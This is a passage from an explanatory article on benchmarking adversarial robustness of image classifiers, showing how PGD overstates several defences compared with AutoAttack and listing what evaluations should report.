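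Ranks can also suggest differences that a smaller test can't detect. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the sixth-ranked network scored 0.2 points higher than the first-ranked one. The margin of error on each score is about 1.4 points, so this doesn't show that the official order is wrong, but choosing between the two on robustness alone would make little sense.

The list changes whenever someone submits a better model, so anyone quoting it should give the date.

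### How PGD can change the order

PGD can also misrank networks that are all moderately robust, unlike the badly broken defences above. Gonçalves and colleagues compared eight additions to PGD training, most of which rescale or suppress the network's activations (its internal signals). All results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Addition | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
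| A3 | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| FTA2C | 50.88% | 45.42% |
| FSR | 50.05% | 45.92% |
| EMFF | 49.63% | 45.84% |
| CIFS | 49.45% | 43.65% |
| RiFT | 49.19% | 46.21% |
| CAS | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| FPCM | 48.22% | 46.14% |
| None | 47.51% | 44.28% |

Every addition appears to help under PGD, but CIFS and CAS make the network slightly less robust under AutoAttack. The ranking also changes from PGD to AutoAttack, with FPCM rising from eighth to third and FTA2C falling from second to sixth. Some of the gaps under AutoAttack are too small to matter, such as the 0.07 points between RiFT and FPCM, but those two were almost a point apart under PGD.

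A3 ranks first under both attacks, but PGD greatly overstates its benefit. It gains 9.5 points over the plain network under PGD and only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also trained the network with A3 and then switched the module off for testing. This lowered accuracy under PGD from 57.01% to 48.87%, but under AutoAttack only from 47.28% to 46.72%. Most of the real gain therefore came from training with the module, while the rescaling itself mainly made PGD less effective.

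The module also uses random noise in the formula that selects which activations to rescale. If the noise stays on during testing, the evaluator should average gradients over repeated runs, which might lower the accuracy further.

#### Fast training methods

The ranking of methods that train on single-step attacks changes less. LIET removes information about the correct label from the starting point of its training attack. NuAT penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and adversarial images. The table gives average accuracies from Pan, whose method combines similar penalties with the guard described earlier. The methods in the last two rows train on a multi-step attack.

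| Training method | CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method | 54.63% | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| GradAlign | not given | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| FGSM with a random start | not given | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| PGD training | not given | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | not given | 50.49% | 26.90% |

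On CIFAR-10, LIET leads NuAT by 1.34 points under PGD but trails it by 0.11 under AutoAttack. The 0.11-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.15 to 0.18 points for both methods, so it is not good evidence that NuAT is better. But the AutoAttack result does show that LIET's lead under PGD was not a lead in robustness. The data set matters far more than this reversal, since NuAT is more than 12 points behind LIET on CIFAR-100.

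On CIFAR-10, Pan's method matches PGD training with averaged weights and trains in 1.05 hours per run instead of roughly two. The comparison is well controlled because all the methods use the same protocol, and a second strong attack gave nearly the same results. But Pan helped to create the benchmark, the second attack and LIET, so an outside test would be valuable.

On CIFAR-100, Pan tried many settings of his training loss and published the AutoAttack accuracy for each. If he used those figures to choose the final setting, its 0.51-point lead over LIET may partly come from picking a setting that happens to suit the test images. Four runs with the final setting differ by less than 0.1 points, but this doesn't rule out the problem because all four use the same setting.

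### Defences side by side

The next table lists the main kinds of defence. Unmarked rows use CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal. Architectures and numbers of test images vary between these rows, so a gap of a few points means little. An asterisk marks rows that can't be compared with the others, and the verdict gives the reason.

For defences that Croce and Hein tested, the PGD column shows results for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. "Repaired" means the attack replaced a useless gradient with an approximation.

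| Defence | Training attack | Claimed | Under PGD | Strongest known attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 7-step PGD | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% | Holds to within about three points |
| TRADES | Iterative attack on the network's outputs | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | Mostly holds, but some settings give masked gradients |
| Plain FGSM training | FGSM | 95.1% under FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | Fails |
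| Pan's guarded training | One step from a random start | 50.5% | 54.6% | 50.5% | Plausible, but needs an outside test |
| A3 with PGD training | 10-step PGD | 47.3% | 57.0% | 47.3% | Small gain under AutoAttack, needs an outside test |
| Feature scattering | Its own attack on the network's features | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% | Overstated, and weaker than PGD training |
| Thermometer encoding | LS-PGA, through a smooth substitute | 80% | 30%, repaired | 30% | Overstated, and weaker than PGD training |
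| k-winners-take-all | Gradient attack that missed real adversarial examples | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.2% | Fails |
| Label smoothing alone | None | No claim | 74.8% | 0.2% | Fails |
| PixelDefend | None | 46% | 9%, repaired | 9% | Mostly fails |
| DiffPure* | None | 62.1% in an earlier test | Not reported under the same scoring | 39.5% by majority vote | Partly holds; random, so the score depends on how failures count |
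| DDN training* | Smallest-change attack | 67.6% | 66.6% | 66.4% | Holds; L2 limit of 0.5 |
| Cascade training* | Single-step attack plus stored iterative examples | 16% | Not reported | 16% | The modest claim holds; epsilon of 0.015 |
| Logit pairing* | PGD | 27.9% | 0.6%, targeted | 0.1% | Released model fails; ImageNet at 16/255, and the claim was for other models |
| Ensemble adversarial training* | Single-step attacks on several networks | 73.0% under transfer attacks | Not reported | About as weak as single-step training | White-box robustness was never claimed; ImageNet at 16/256 |
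| Training on two norms* | L-infinity and L1 attacks | 61.1% | Not reported separately | 58.0% when the attacker mixes the two | Holds for separate attacks; L-infinity limit of 4/255 plus an L1 limit |

Among the unmarked rows, high accuracy under PGD does not reliably predict the final result. Excluding the repaired and single-step cases, label smoothing has the highest PGD score but almost no robustness. PGD training has one of the lower PGD scores, but its accuracy falls by less than a point under the strongest attack.

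The "strongest known attack" column also depends on how much effort people have put into breaking each defence. PGD training has withstood attacks by many independent groups since 2017, while the figures for A3 and Pan's method come from their own developers. A small gap between the claim and the strongest attack is therefore much better evidence of robustness for PGD training than for the other two.

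### What to report

A paper that gives the following details lets readers judge the result and compare it with others.

- The data set, any preparation of the test images, the norm, and epsilon on a stated scale.
- The architecture, any extra or generated training data, pre-training, weight averaging and training time.
- The number of test images and how the evaluator chose them, with the margin of error.
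- The result of every training run, including any that collapsed.
- How the developers chose the checkpoint, and on which images.
- Clean accuracy for exactly the same weights.
- Each attack's loss, steps, step size, restarts and targets, along with its separate accuracy.
- The accuracy when an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.
- For a defence with added steps or randomness, the adaptive attack, any approximated gradients and the rule for counting a failure.
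- A baseline with the same architecture, data and training aids, tested on the same images.
- The code, the weights and the result for each image.
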